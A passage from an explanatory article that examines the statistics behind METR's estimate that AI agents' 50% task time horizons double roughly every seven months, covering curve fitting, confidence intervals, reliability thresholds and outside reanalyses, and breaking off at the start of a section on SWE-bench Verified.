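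Repeated attempts at the same task can show whether the hazard is constant, falling or rising. If it is constant, an agent is as likely to pass a one-hour task twice as to pass a two-hour task once, however much tasks vary in difficulty. If it falls, passing the two-hour task once is more likely, and if it rises, passing the one-hour task twice is more likely. Zhao applied this test to METR's public data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For all five models with horizons of at least 100 minutes in METR's original data release, the results pointed to a rising hazard.

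The second finding is fragile. In METR's larger 2026 suite, it held for nine of ten leading models in the main analysis but for none when Zhao used only the tasks that people had been timed on. The test also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one. METR's data can't confirm either assumption. Zhao notes that the result could also arise if difficulty for AI grows faster than human time. The work is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics, which Zhao then checked. Settling the question would require giving agents the same task at several lengths.

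This dispute has little effect on the seven-month figure, which is based on 50% horizons. Any reasonable curve has to cross 50% near the task lengths where an agent passes about half its tasks. The accounts differ much more on how long agents will take to become highly reliable.

### Whether 50% is too low a bar

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the 50% threshold in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* in May 2026, after METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Some commentators worried that METR's tasks could no longer measure the best models. Marcus replied that this was true only at "the arbitrary 50% success level", and that the same tasks would leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% and even more at 95%. He argued that unreliability is the central problem with generative AI and that a chart of 50%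 success doesn't address it.

Marcus is right about what the headline number leaves out, and Thomas Kwa of METR has made a similar point about work that needs a 98% success rate. If the 50% horizon were still 4 to 6 times the 80% horizon, as in the 2025 paper, a 16-hour horizon at 50% would correspond to roughly 3 to 4 hours at 80%. METR uses 50% because higher success rates are harder to measure. Kwa and colleagues explain that measuring a horizon at a given success rate requires many tasks that the agent passes at about that rate. At 95% or more, METR would need a very large set of tasks with almost no errors. If faulty scoring programs rejected correct answers on two tasks in a hundred, even a perfect agent would appear to succeed only 98% of the time.

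The length of tasks that models could complete fairly dependably, at the 80% threshold, grew just as fast as the length of tasks they passed about half the time, which answers part of the objection. Marcus acknowledges that the 80% chart has the same general shape at a lower level. His objection therefore applies mainly to how long the horizons are, and a seven-month doubling time could be correct even if 50% is a poor standard for useful work.

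But many jobs require far more than 80% reliability, and the trend at 80% doesn't establish the trend at 99%. Marcus points out that nobody has the data to say whether the curves continue there. Extrapolating the fitted curves doesn't solve the problem. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the logistic curve gives a 99% horizon of just under 40 seconds and a constant hazard gives about 50 seconds, and both fall in the gap between the task lengths in SWAA and HCAST.

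Forecasts for high reliability are also sensitive to the shape of the curve. Ord calculated that, with a constant hazard and a seven-month doubling time, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon, and the 99.9% horizon about six years after. With a logistic curve and a β of 0.8, which is within the range that METR's 80% horizons imply, the delays would be closer to five and seven years. These figures also assume that β stays constant. If developers made agents more consistent without extending the longest tasks they can do, β would rise and the delays would shrink, but the 50% horizon would barely change.

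## The fitted line, its fit and its confidence interval

METR's chart plots each frontier model's 50% time horizon against the date its developer first announced the model. The March 2025 version of the paper fits a line to 11 of these points, and the current version adds o3 as a twelfth.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | about 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 (stand-in) | May 2020 | under 1 minute |
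| GPT-3.5 (stand-in) | March 2022 | near the gap between SWAA and HCAST |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes |
| GPT-4 (November version) | November 2023 | 8.6 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 6.4 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 18 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer version) | October 2024 | 29 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes |
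| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes |
| o3 (current version only) | April 2025 | 110 minutes |

The figure for the first GPT-4 comes from METR's January 2026 update. The update's horizons for the original tasks differ slightly from the paper's, with 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of 59. The entries for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are approximate, inferred from their stand-ins' scores on SWAA and HCAST.

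The points are unevenly spaced in time. Four cover the first four years, from GPT-2 to the first GPT-4, while six cover the year from March 2024 to February 2025. The horizons also don't rise at every step. Claude 3 Opus, which came out four months after the November version of GPT-4, has a shorter horizon.

### From a slope to a doubling time

Kwa and colleagues fit the line by ordinary least squares, the standard way of drawing a straight line through scattered points. The equation is

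log₂ h = a + b × d

where h is a model's horizon and d is its release date, counted in days. The method finds the values of a and b that make the squared vertical distances between the points and the line add up to as little as possible. Because the logarithm is in base 2, b is the number of doublings per day, and the doubling time is 1/b. A doubling time of 212 days corresponds to a b of about 0.0047, or 1.7 doublings a year. With natural logarithms the doubling time would be ln 2 / b, and the result would be the same.

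Taking logarithms also affects how much each model influences the fit. If METR fitted a curve to the horizons in minutes, a 50% error would be half an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one second for GPT-2, so the newest models would almost entirely determine the curve. On a logarithmic scale, a 50% error is the same distance for both.

The first and last points of the March 2025 series give a quick check on the doubling time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes is 1,770 times GPT-2's two seconds, which is 10.8 doublings. The two releases were 2,202 days apart, so each doubling took about 204 days. GPT-2's "about two seconds" could mean anything from 1.5 to 2.5, which would give 197 to 210 days. Using o3 as the last point gives 11.7 doublings in 2,253 days, or about 193 days each.

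Both results are shorter than the published doubling times because Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 lie above the fitted line. Least squares uses all the points, so a high last point has less influence. A line fitted to the nine models with numerical horizons from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, excluding GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, has a doubling time of about 214 days, close to METR's 212.

### The two published estimates

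| | March 2025 version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Newest model | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 |
| Models in the fit | 11 | 12 |
| Doubling time | 212 days (7.0 months) | 207 days (6.8 months) |
| 95% interval | 171 to 249 days | 166 to 240 days |
| Interval in months | 5.6 to 8.2 | 5.5 to 7.9 |
| Growth per year | 3.3-fold | 3.4-fold |
| Interval for growth per year | 2.8-fold to 4.4-fold | 2.9-fold to 4.6-fold |
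| R² of the line | at least 0.96 | at least 0.96 |

The five-day difference between the versions is small compared with the confidence intervals, which are both more than 70 days wide. Adding a model above the line makes the line steeper, so o3 probably explains at least part of the change. Both versions contain a worked example that uses a doubling time of 218 days, which may be left over from an earlier run. Differences of this size don't affect METR's conclusions.

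In the March 2025 version, the fastest growth rate in the confidence interval projects a time horizon about 1.6 times as long as the slowest does after one year, and about ten times as long after five years. The seven-month estimate is therefore a good summary of the past but an imprecise basis for long projections. Kwa and colleagues concluded that a rate much slower than one doubling every eight months was unlikely on their tasks.

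### What the R² shows

R² is the share of the variation in the log horizons that the line accounts for. Both versions of the paper give an R² of at least 0.96, "depending on the exact data and methodology". The line through the nine models above has an R² of about 0.97.

The fit is good evidence that horizons grew by a large factor and that an exponential describes the overall growth well. The points cover nearly eleven doublings, from seconds to an hour, and most lie within one doubling of the line. A model's release date alone is therefore enough to estimate its horizon to within roughly a factor of two.

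Much of the high R² comes from GPT-2, a very old model with a very short horizon. Without it, the R² of the remaining eight models falls to about 0.81, although the doubling time changes only from 214 to 199 days. The newer models are no further from the line than before, but they cover a smaller range, so the same scatter is a larger share of the variation.

A high R² also doesn't establish that the rate was constant. Consider a hypothetical series that starts at two seconds, doubles every eight months until the end of 2023, and doubles every four months from then on. Sampled at the release dates of the 11 models from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it would end at about 58 minutes. A single straight line fitted to those points would have an R² of about 0.98 and a doubling time of about 212 days. Both figures are almost the same as METR's, even though the growth rate doubles partway through.

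Looking at which points lie above the line and which lie below is more useful for finding out whether the rate changed. At Claude 3 Opus's release date, the line through the nine models gives a horizon of about 12 minutes, against a measured 6.4. At GPT-4o's, it gives about 16 minutes, against a measured 9.2. By early 2025 the measured horizons are above the line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has 59 minutes where the line gives 39, and o3 has 110 minutes where the line, extended to April 2025, gives about 46.

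A faster recent rate would put points below the fitted line in early 2024 and above it in 2025. But with only six or seven models, one strong or weak release could create much of this pattern. Kwa and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that the trend "may be faster" in 2024 and early 2025, but that the gap between the newest models and the line was hard to distinguish from noise. The gap remained when they gave agents partial credit instead of scoring each run as a pass or a fail. They left a formal test for a change in slope to future work.

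The current version has stronger evidence that the newest model, o3, is unusual. Kwa and colleagues report that it lies above the long-run trend with a p-value of 0.006, which means chance alone would rarely put a model so far above the line. A single high point doesn't establish a new rate, though, since it could be the start of faster growth or just an unusually strong model. Fits to the recent models alone give shorter doubling times, but they use few points.

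### Why METR fitted an exponential

Kwa and colleagues also tried two other simple curves, one linear and one hyperbolic, and found that both fitted poorly.

With linear growth, the horizon increases by the same number of minutes each year. A straight line from GPT-2's two seconds to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes rises by about ten minutes a year. It would give GPT-3 a horizon of about 13 minutes, although the model tested in its place failed every task longer than one minute. It would give the first GPT-4 a horizon of about 40 minutes instead of 5.

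A hyperbolic curve grows slowly, then ever faster, until it reaches infinity on a definite date. A simple hyperbola through the same two end points errs in the opposite direction from the linear curve. It would give GPT-4 a horizon of about six seconds in March 2023 and reach infinity about a day after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The best-fitting linear and hyperbolic curves come closer to the data because they don't have to pass through the end points, but neither shape matches a series that grew by a similar factor in its early and late years.

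METR considered more flexible curves but chose not to fit them, mainly because the exponential already fits 11 points very well with only two parameters. A curve with more parameters would fit at least as well, but partly by fitting the errors in individual horizon estimates, which would make its predictions worse.

One candidate was a double exponential, in which the logarithm of the horizon grows exponentially. It includes the ordinary exponential as a limiting case, because e^x is close to 1 + x when x is small, so a double exponential with a very small growth parameter is almost a straight line on METR's log-scale chart. It can therefore fit the data at least as well as the straight line. To show that the extra parameter was necessary, METR would need an improvement larger than noise would produce, which is hard to detect with only 11 data points.

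Another was a logistic curve over time, which starts like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling. (This is a different use of the logistic function from the one that gives each model's horizon.) A ceiling has almost no effect on the data until the horizons are close to it. If horizons were going to level off at ten hours, the logistic curve would be only about 10% below the exponential when they reached one hour, which is too small a gap to see in measurements that are uncertain by a factor of two.

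The paper explains that the early part of a logistic curve looks very similar to an exponential, so the data can't show whether or when horizon growth will plateau. METR's reference page is less accurate when it calls the logistic curve "a poor fit" because growth has shown no sign of slowing. A logistic curve would fit the past data about as well as the exponential does, but its ceiling would be close to a guess because, as the reference page also says, small differences in the data could produce wildly different ceilings.

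METR also considered statistical models in which growth is random and can accelerate towards infinity, such as the one the economist David Roodman applied to the history of the world economy in 2020. These models often give very wide ranges for the future. Kwa and colleagues accept that wide ranges may be appropriate for a long forecast, but decided that building such a model was beyond the paper's scope.

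These arguments justify the exponential as a description of 2019 to 2025. They are weaker as evidence about which curve produced the data, because METR rejected the more flexible curves for having too many parameters, not because they fit the measurements poorly. METR also doesn't expect the exponential to hold forever. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI able to do every task a human expert can, at a given success rate, would have an infinite horizon at that rate. Growth would have to become faster than exponential before anyone could build such a system.

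### How METR calculated the interval

METR got its intervals from a hierarchical bootstrap. A bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary with new data by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data already collected. METR's version has three levels, and one round works as follows:

1. METR draws task families at random until it has as many as it started with. It can draw the same family more than once, so a typical round includes some families two or three times and leaves out about a third of them.
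2. Within each family it has drawn, METR draws tasks in the same way.
3. For each task, METR draws from the roughly eight runs that each agent made.
4. METR fits a new logistic curve for every model, reads off the new horizons, and fits a new line through them. The slope gives one doubling time.

METR repeated this 10,000 times, and the 95% interval contains the middle 95% of the resulting doubling times. In the March 2025 version it runs from 171 to 249 days, or from 19% below to 17% above the estimate of 212 days.

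Tasks in the same family aren't independent, so resampling tasks from a single pool would make the confidence interval too narrow. Resampling whole families shows how the estimate changes when a kind of task is missing or appears twice.

The 10,000 bootstrap rounds make the ends of the interval stable but add no information about the models, since every round reuses the same 170 tasks. Bootstraps are also less reliable when they have few groups to draw from, which is a concern for the oldest models because almost all the evidence about GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 comes from the five SWAA families.

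METR explained in its January 2026 update that the intervals describe how far an estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks. They are therefore too wide for judging how much an estimate would change if METR ran the same agent on the same tasks again.

### Why the slope is more certain than any single horizon

The intervals for individual models are much wider than the interval for the doubling time. These are from METR's January 2026 update and use the original tasks:

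| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 2.5 to 10.3 minutes | 4.1 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 4.0 to 16.1 minutes | 4.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 28 to 94 minutes | 3.4 |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 48 to 165 minutes | 3.4 |

For the doubling time, the upper end of the interval is only about 1.5 times the lower end.

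Kwa and colleagues attribute the difference to errors that the models' horizons share. If METR's suite contained so many easy tasks that every horizon came out at twice its true value, the points and the fitted line would all be one doubling too high on the logarithmic chart. The line's slope, and therefore the doubling time, would still be correct.

For this reason, METR is more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon. METR may also be able to tell which of two models is better even if their intervals overlap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interval overlaps o3's, but both models attempted the same tasks, and an easier set of tasks would have raised both horizons.

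But the errors don't cancel completely, because the oldest and newest models depend on different tasks. GPT-2's horizon comes almost entirely from SWAA, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's mostly from HCAST. If the HCAST tasks were unusually easy for AI, the newer models' horizons would be too long and GPT-2's would hardly change, so the line would be too steep. For an error of a given size, the change in slope depends only on the models' release dates. Doubling the horizons of the eight models from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but not those of the three older ones, would shorten the doubling time from 212 to about 189 days. Halving the eight horizons instead would lengthen it to about 242 days.

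Much of the interval's width probably comes from errors that newer models share with one another but not with the oldest ones. If each of the 11 horizons were uncertain by a factor of two in either direction and the errors were independent, most of them would average out, and the doubling time would be uncertain by only about 9%. METR's figure is 19%, about twice as much.

### What the interval leaves out

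The interval includes the uncertainty from METR's limited number of tasks and runs. It assumes that everything else in the analysis is correct.

METR didn't resample the models when it calculated the confidence interval, so every round uses the same 11 or 12. GPT-2 has a large influence on the slope because it is much older than most of the others. If its true horizon were one second or four seconds instead of two, the doubling time would change by about 13 days. The same proportional error in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon would change it by about 6 days. The interval also doesn't account for the possibility that the stand-ins for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 perform differently from the originals, or that METR got more out of some models than others by putting extra work into their scaffolds.

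Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of model choice separately, in a sensitivity analysis of their forecast. They resampled the models, varied the weighting and regularisation, and multiplied each task's human time by a random factor based on how much baseliners' times varied. They concluded that most of the uncertainty about the past trend came from the limited set of tasks and runs, which the confidence interval accounts for.

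That conclusion covers random errors in the human times, which tend to cancel across 170 tasks, but not errors that affect a whole group of tasks in the same direction. For example, HCAST times include time spent reading instructions, while SWAA times don't. If the HCAST times were all twice as long as they should be relative to the SWAA times, the newer models' horizons would also be about twice too long, and the corrected doubling time would be about 242 days. That is still inside the March 2025 interval, but this kind of error would add to the uncertainty the interval already includes.

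Errors in the long tasks could have the opposite effect, because METR probably underestimates how long those tasks take humans. The bootstrap can't show which error is larger, because it keeps each task's human time fixed.

The interval also doesn't account for differences between METR's tasks and real work. Each round of the bootstrap draws from self-contained tasks that METR chose and that a program can score, so the interval applies only to tasks of that kind. If agents had improved more slowly at the less tidy work that programmers do in their jobs, the bootstrap could not detect it. METR concluded that even the tasks it added to its own suite in January 2026 probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty than the earlier ones.

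The March 2025 interval is equivalent to 1.5 to 2.1 doublings a year, much narrower than the range of one to four in METR's announcement.

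## Repeating the analysis with other data and other choices

METR first estimated the trend using only HCAST and RE-Bench, without SWAA tasks. In this exploratory work, described in the March 2025 version of their paper, Kwa and colleagues measured nine frontier and near-frontier models from 2023 and 2024. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet added, the horizon doubled about every six months. Only two of the models, both versions of GPT-4, came from 2023, and when the researchers kept only the 2024 models, the doubling time fell to about three months. Over five years, a six-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about a thousand and a three-month one by about a million, so these data could not support a forecast.

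Because SWAA extended the data back to 2019, Kwa and colleagues could also fit a line to the models since 2023 without any SWAA tasks, extend it backwards, and check whether it agreed with the older models.

### The fit since 2023

The two versions of the paper give these doubling times for different periods:

| Version | Models released | Tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to 2025 | All three suites | 212 days |
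| March 2025 | 2023 to 2025 | HCAST and RE-Bench | 191 days |
| March 2025 | 2024 | All three suites | 104 days |
| Current | 2019 to 2025 | All three suites | 207 days |
| Current | 2023 to 2025 | HCAST and RE-Bench | about 172 days |
| Current | 2024 | All three suites | 143 days |

In the March 2025 version, Kwa and colleagues wrote that 212 days "closely matches" 191. The gap is 11%, and 191 days is well inside the 95% interval of 171 to 249 days for the full series. In the current version, they put the growth rate since 2023 about 20% above the long-run rate. That gives a doubling time of 172 days, which is still inside the current version's interval but close to its fast end of 166 days. They say the trend in 2024 and early 2025 "may be faster", mainly because o3 is so far above the long-run line, but they still conclude in the robustness section that the two trends agree.

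Adding o3 is enough to explain most of the change. A line through the published horizons of the eight models from the first GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a doubling time of 199 days, and including o3 shortens it to about 174. If the line also includes GPT-2, o3 shortens the doubling time only from 214 to 207 days, because a strong model at the end of a series changes the slope much less when the series covers six years instead of two.

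Both short lines are also very uncertain. Based only on the models' scatter around each line, the 95% interval for the doubling time is about 135 to 380 days without o3 and about 125 to 290 days with it. So neither the close match in the March 2025 version nor the 20% gap in the current one is strong evidence about whether growth had sped up.

Extending the line backward is more informative, because it covers four more years. The eight-model line, extended to February 2019, gives GPT-2 a horizon of 1.2 seconds, compared with the two seconds measured. With o3 included, the line gives half a second, which is two doublings too low. A line through the five frontier models of 2024 would give GPT-2 about three thousandths of a second, so the 2024 rate, even if it was real, can't have held since 2019.

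The 2024 doubling time is also the least stable figure in the table, rising 38% between the two versions, from 104 to 143 days. Kwa and colleagues say they have low confidence in the trend for 2024 and 2025 because only seven frontier models appeared in that time. The forecast for a one-month horizon depends heavily on which trend is used. The long-run trend puts it around mid-2029, while the 2024–2025 trend puts half of the probability in 2027 or even late 2026.

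### How much the early years depend on SWAA

Without SWAA, the trend line would have no usable points before March 2023, because the older models pass almost no other tasks. The time horizon doubled about seven times between GPT-2, at two seconds, and the first GPT-4, at 5.4 minutes. So about two-thirds of the doublings up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet happened in the four years for which the trend depends on SWAA's 66 short questions.

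The time horizon grew about equally fast before and after GPT-4. Measured from the first model to the last in each period, it doubled every 203 days from GPT-2 to the first GPT-4 and every 207 days from there to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the second period ends with o3 instead, the doubling time is 176 days.

This comparison is sensitive to the estimate of GPT-4's horizon, because GPT-4 ends the early period and starts the later one. If its true horizon were 2.7 minutes instead of 5.4, which is within METR's 95% interval of 2.5 to 10.3 minutes, the early doubling time would be 235 days and the later one 160, and growth would seem to have accelerated sharply. The growth rate over the whole period would hardly change.

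METR's formula doesn't correct for lucky guesses, which matter most for the oldest models. Suppose every SWAA question were multiple-choice, with a one-in-four chance of guessing right. GPT-2's score of 40% would then mean it knew the answers to only 20% of the questions and guessed a quarter of the rest correctly. Corrected for guessing, the GPT-3 stand-in's 65% would fall to about 53%, while the GPT-3.5 stand-in's 95% would hardly change. If success declines with task length about as steeply as it does for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-2's horizon would be two to three times shorter, and the doubling time would fall from 212 days to about 190.

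That is a crude upper limit, since two of the five families aren't multiple choice. Lucky guesses make the oldest models look better than they were, which makes progress look slower. The corrected doubling time is well inside the published interval.

METR has measured the models from 2019 to 2022 on only one set of tasks. When it moved to its larger suite in January 2026, it re-estimated only models from 2023 onwards, so it could not compare the two suites' growth rates over the full period. It did find that the trend is "somewhat sensitive to task composition".

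### METR's variations in method

Like an error in the task suite, a change of method alters the slope only if it affects early and late models differently.

Kwa and colleagues tried ten combinations of regularisation penalty and task weighting, with and without the reduced weight for large task families. They also replaced ordinary least squares with a weighted version that gives more influence to models with more precise horizon estimates. They report that the fit is not sensitive to any of these choices.

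Regularisation matters more for later models. In March 2026 METR reported that fixing a mistake in its regularisation had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' horizons by less. The likely reason is that regularisation penalises steep curves, which flattens them. When a model has many successes and failures on either side of its horizon, flattening the curve barely moves the point where it crosses 50%. When a model passes nearly every task, a flatter curve reaches 50% at much longer task lengths, where METR has few tasks. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or ten weeks of progress at the seven-month rate.

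Scoring has a larger effect on the level of the horizons. When Kwa and colleagues replaced pass-or-fail results with continuous scores, the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest model in the March 2025 version, rose from 59 minutes to nearly two hours, almost one doubling, because agents often make partial progress on tasks that they don't finish. The doubling time would be about six days shorter if no other model's horizon changed, and would stay the same if every model's horizon rose by the same factor. In principle, partial credit could steepen the trend line, since newer agents are more likely to get partway through a long task, but the newest models were above the long-run trend under either scoring method.

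Only seven of the suite's 170 tasks come from RE-Bench, but all seven are long, and the suite has few other long tasks. Including them raises a model's horizon if the model does better on them than its curve predicts, and lowers it if the model does worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 4%, below the predicted 11%, while o3 scored 40%, above the roughly 20% that a curve with its horizon would predict. Removing RE-Bench should therefore raise Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon slightly and lower o3's, narrowing the gap between them.

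The same thing happened on a larger scale with a later model. METR's March 2026 note on modelling choices reports that about 15% of the tasks in its larger suite are public. Leaving them out makes little difference to most models' 50% horizons, but it cuts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, by 40%, because that model scores highly on RE-Bench. METR considers those scores legitimate. A small group of long tasks can therefore move the latest point on the chart by more than half a doubling.

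Leaving out one model at a time, a simpler version of METR's test of redrawing the models at random, shows that no single model is responsible for the seven-month result. Without GPT-2, the doubling time of the line fitted to nine models falls from 214 to 199 days. Leaving out any one of the models from GPT-4 onwards gives between 212 and 219 days.

### Uncertainty in the human times

All these variations either treat each task's human time as exact or add random noise to it. One of Witkin's objections is that METR timed too few people, and public data are enough to test how much this matters.

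*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on LessWrong on 29 November 2026, is a reanalysis that carries the uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons and the doubling time. It covers failed attempts, tasks with only a few successful attempts, and tasks whose lengths METR estimated. AI wrote practically all the code, so an independent check would be worthwhile.

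The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. On METR's 212-day estimate, that would be at most three weeks. The horizons were less stable:

- Their confidence intervals became 14% wider when the analysis included uncertainty in the human times.
- Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one baseliner and another moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At that size, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes could be anything from 26 minutes to about two and a quarter hours.

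The doubling time is steadier than the individual horizons because the models share most of these errors. Even if failed attempts raised the oldest model's horizon by 28% and the newest one's by 47%, the difference would add only a fifth of a doubling to a series that covers about eleven.

The factor of 2.3 also gives an idea of what would happen if METR rated each task by its fastest or slowest successful baseliner instead of the geometric mean. Using the fastest would shorten every task's rated length, and therefore every horizon. The slope would change only if baseliners' times vary more at some task lengths than at others. That is plausible, because a one-step question allows fewer approaches than a day of programming.

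Random errors in the human times flatten an agent's success curve. Suppose an agent passes every task that truly takes under an hour and fails every longer one. If METR rates some two-hour tasks at 30 minutes and some 30-minute tasks at two hours, the agent will seem to fail some short tasks and pass some long ones. Its 80% horizon shrinks, but its 50% horizon stays close to an hour as long as the errors are equally common in both directions. METR has tried to measure this effect with simulation-extrapolation, which Zhao mentions in a survey of earlier work. This method adds noise to the task lengths in steps, records how the estimates change, and extrapolates back to what they would be with no noise.

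ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger baseliners worked on the harder tasks, and says that such a bias could change the doubling time. A strong programmer might need eight hours for a task that would take a typical baseliner sixteen. METR would then rate the task at eight hours instead of sixteen, and a model that passed it would get less credit.

If the short tasks went to typical baseliners, this error would make the ratings for long tasks too low. Suppose METR's ratings are right at ten minutes and half of what they should be at eight hours, with the error growing steadily in between. The rated range covers 5.6 doublings, but the true range covers 6.6. True progress over that range would be about 18% faster than measured, and the doubling time since 2023 would be about 162 days instead of 191. If the stronger people had done the easier tasks, the measured growth would be too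 fast instead.

This bias would add to the one METR already suspects from leaving out people who fail long tasks. Witkin argues that specialists would save the most time on long tasks, which would have the opposite effect, so the direction of the total error remains unclear.

Separating a person's speed from a task's difficulty requires knowing who attempted which task. Baseliners made about four attempts each, so a statistical model could compare each person's times on several tasks with other people's times on the same tasks, as item response theory does with exam answers. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to do this.

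Drew Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of the newer suite's 228 tasks as lacking a valid measured time, compared with 12% of the tasks in the original study.

### Other statistical models

METR fits its curves with only two parameters per model, so success on very long tasks can affect the estimate for short ones. If a model starts to pass more tasks at the length where it used to succeed 20% of the time, its fitted curve becomes flatter, which can lower its 80% horizon even though it has become more capable. In January 2026 METR wrote that a spline, a more flexible curve made of several smooth pieces, would be better. METR would require the spline to fall steadily as tasks get longer. It had not used one partly because the 80% horizon began as something of an afterthought, and partly because it wanted methods that readers could easily understand.

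Two months later, METR tried alternatives to the logistic curve. It found that the logistic curve is very sensitive to results on very easy tasks, where a few unexpected failures are enough to flatten it. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A 35% cut is about 0.6 of a doubling, or a little over four months at the seven-month rate. The choice of curve therefore matters much more for estimating how long a task the latest model can do than for estimating the average growth rate over six years.

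Nguyen and Fithian carried out the most thorough outside reanalysis of the curves. METR had fitted a separate spline for each AI, but these predicted results no better than a simpler logistic model in which all the AIs share one slope. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted one spline for all the AIs, which describes how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. Their second model also lets each task be harder or easier than its length suggests, and lets tasks in the same family resemble one another in difficulty.

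They split the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model to four, predicted the results in the fifth, and repeated this for each group. Their main comparison was with the shared-slope logistic model, which beat METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. Both new models beat the shared-slope model on all 12. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for most individual AIs the difference was too small to distinguish from noise.

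Those horizons fall between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which tasks that take humans longer are hardly any more difficult for AI, so a small change in an agent's success rate greatly changes its 50% time horizon. Some of the re-estimated horizons fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest AIs, the new curves nearly match METR's.

This matters most for estimates that start in 2023, because the first GPT-4 and the four frontier models after it all have horizons in this region. The long-run slope depends more on GPT-2 at one end and the newest models at the other. Nguyen and Fithian say they don't challenge the exponential growth. Their models don't use release dates, so the method doesn't force the horizons onto a straight line.

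Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's general ability, a single number based on its results on all the tasks. After rescaling, these abilities matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996. The abilities fit METR's chart better than the new horizons do. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR's method may measure this kind of ability more than it measures time horizons. The match supports the view that ability on these tasks rose steadily over time. It can't confirm the seven-month figure, though, because they chose the scale that brought the abilities closest to METR's horizons.

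Eight attempts at one task provide much less information than single attempts at eight different tasks, because an agent that passes a task once will usually pass it again. If an agent's attempts at a task were independent, with the success rate that the logistic model predicts for a task of that length, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures. In METR's data, 83% are. METR's confidence interval accounts for most of this, since its bootstrap resamples whole tasks and task families as well as runs.

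The suite is small because of cost. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, Thomas Kwa said that time horizon is an interpretable measure but uses data inefficiently, and that METR made about as few tasks as it could while still getting acceptable error bars.

Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, used a Bayesian model that also allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. He fitted four differently shaped trends to the horizons and found that they described the data about equally well. The data therefore don't show whether growth is a steady exponential or follows a trend that bends, as METR had already acknowledged for its 11 points in 2025. Moss notes that his intervals are too narrow because he treats the human times as known.

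Moss also argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because they describe a task of typical difficulty for its length. In a simplified example, an agent has a 50% horizon of one hour, and its odds of success fall fourfold each time the length of a typical task doubles. It would therefore succeed on 80% of typical 30-minute tasks. If half the tasks are instead as hard as typical tasks eight times as long, and the other half are as easy as typical tasks one-eighth as long, the average success rate at one hour is still 50%, because the hard and easy tasks balance out. But the agent passes nearly all the easy tasks at shorter lengths, so its overall success rate reaches 80% only when it passes about 60% of the hard ones, which happens at about six minutes.

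METR may already account for much of this, because its regression pools the hard and easy tasks of each length, estimating an average over both. When METR tested alternative curves, the 80% horizons of recent models also moved in the opposite direction, rising instead of falling. The level of the 80% horizon is therefore in doubt, although Moss estimates that the error would move forecasts by at most about a year.

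### A definition that changes the slope

Redefining the horizon produces a larger change. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines a model's horizon as the longest task on which it is more reliable than the human baseliners. This horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

Most of the difference follows from the geometry of the two curves. The new horizon t is the length at which the model's logistic curve crosses the human one:

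log t = (β log h − β′ log h′) / (β − β′)

Here h and β are the model's 50% horizon and slope, h′ and β′ are the baseliners', and t is the task length at which the model matches people. If the slopes stay fixed, t doubles β/(β − β′) times each time h doubles. METR calculated a 50% horizon of 90 minutes for the baseliners. If the model's slope is 1 and the baseliners' is 0.5, a model with a 59-minute horizon matches people at about 39 minutes. When its horizon doubles to 118 minutes, t rises fourfold, to about 155 minutes.

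The ratio of 6.8 to 1.9 months is about 3.6, which the formula gives if the human slope is about 72% of the model's. The faster doubling is therefore compatible with the same improvement in the models. It also depends heavily on the human slope. If that slope were 80% of the model's, the multiplier would be 5, and if the two slopes were equal, the curves would never cross. The human slope comes from the baseliners' failure rates, which METR itself distrusts.

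## The check on SWE-bench Verified

Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of real software bugs that METR did not write, because reanalysing METR's data can't reveal a problem with the tasks METR selected. The horizon grew exponentially there too, but it doubled about every 70 days, roughly three times as fast as in the seven-month estimate.

### What the benchmark contains

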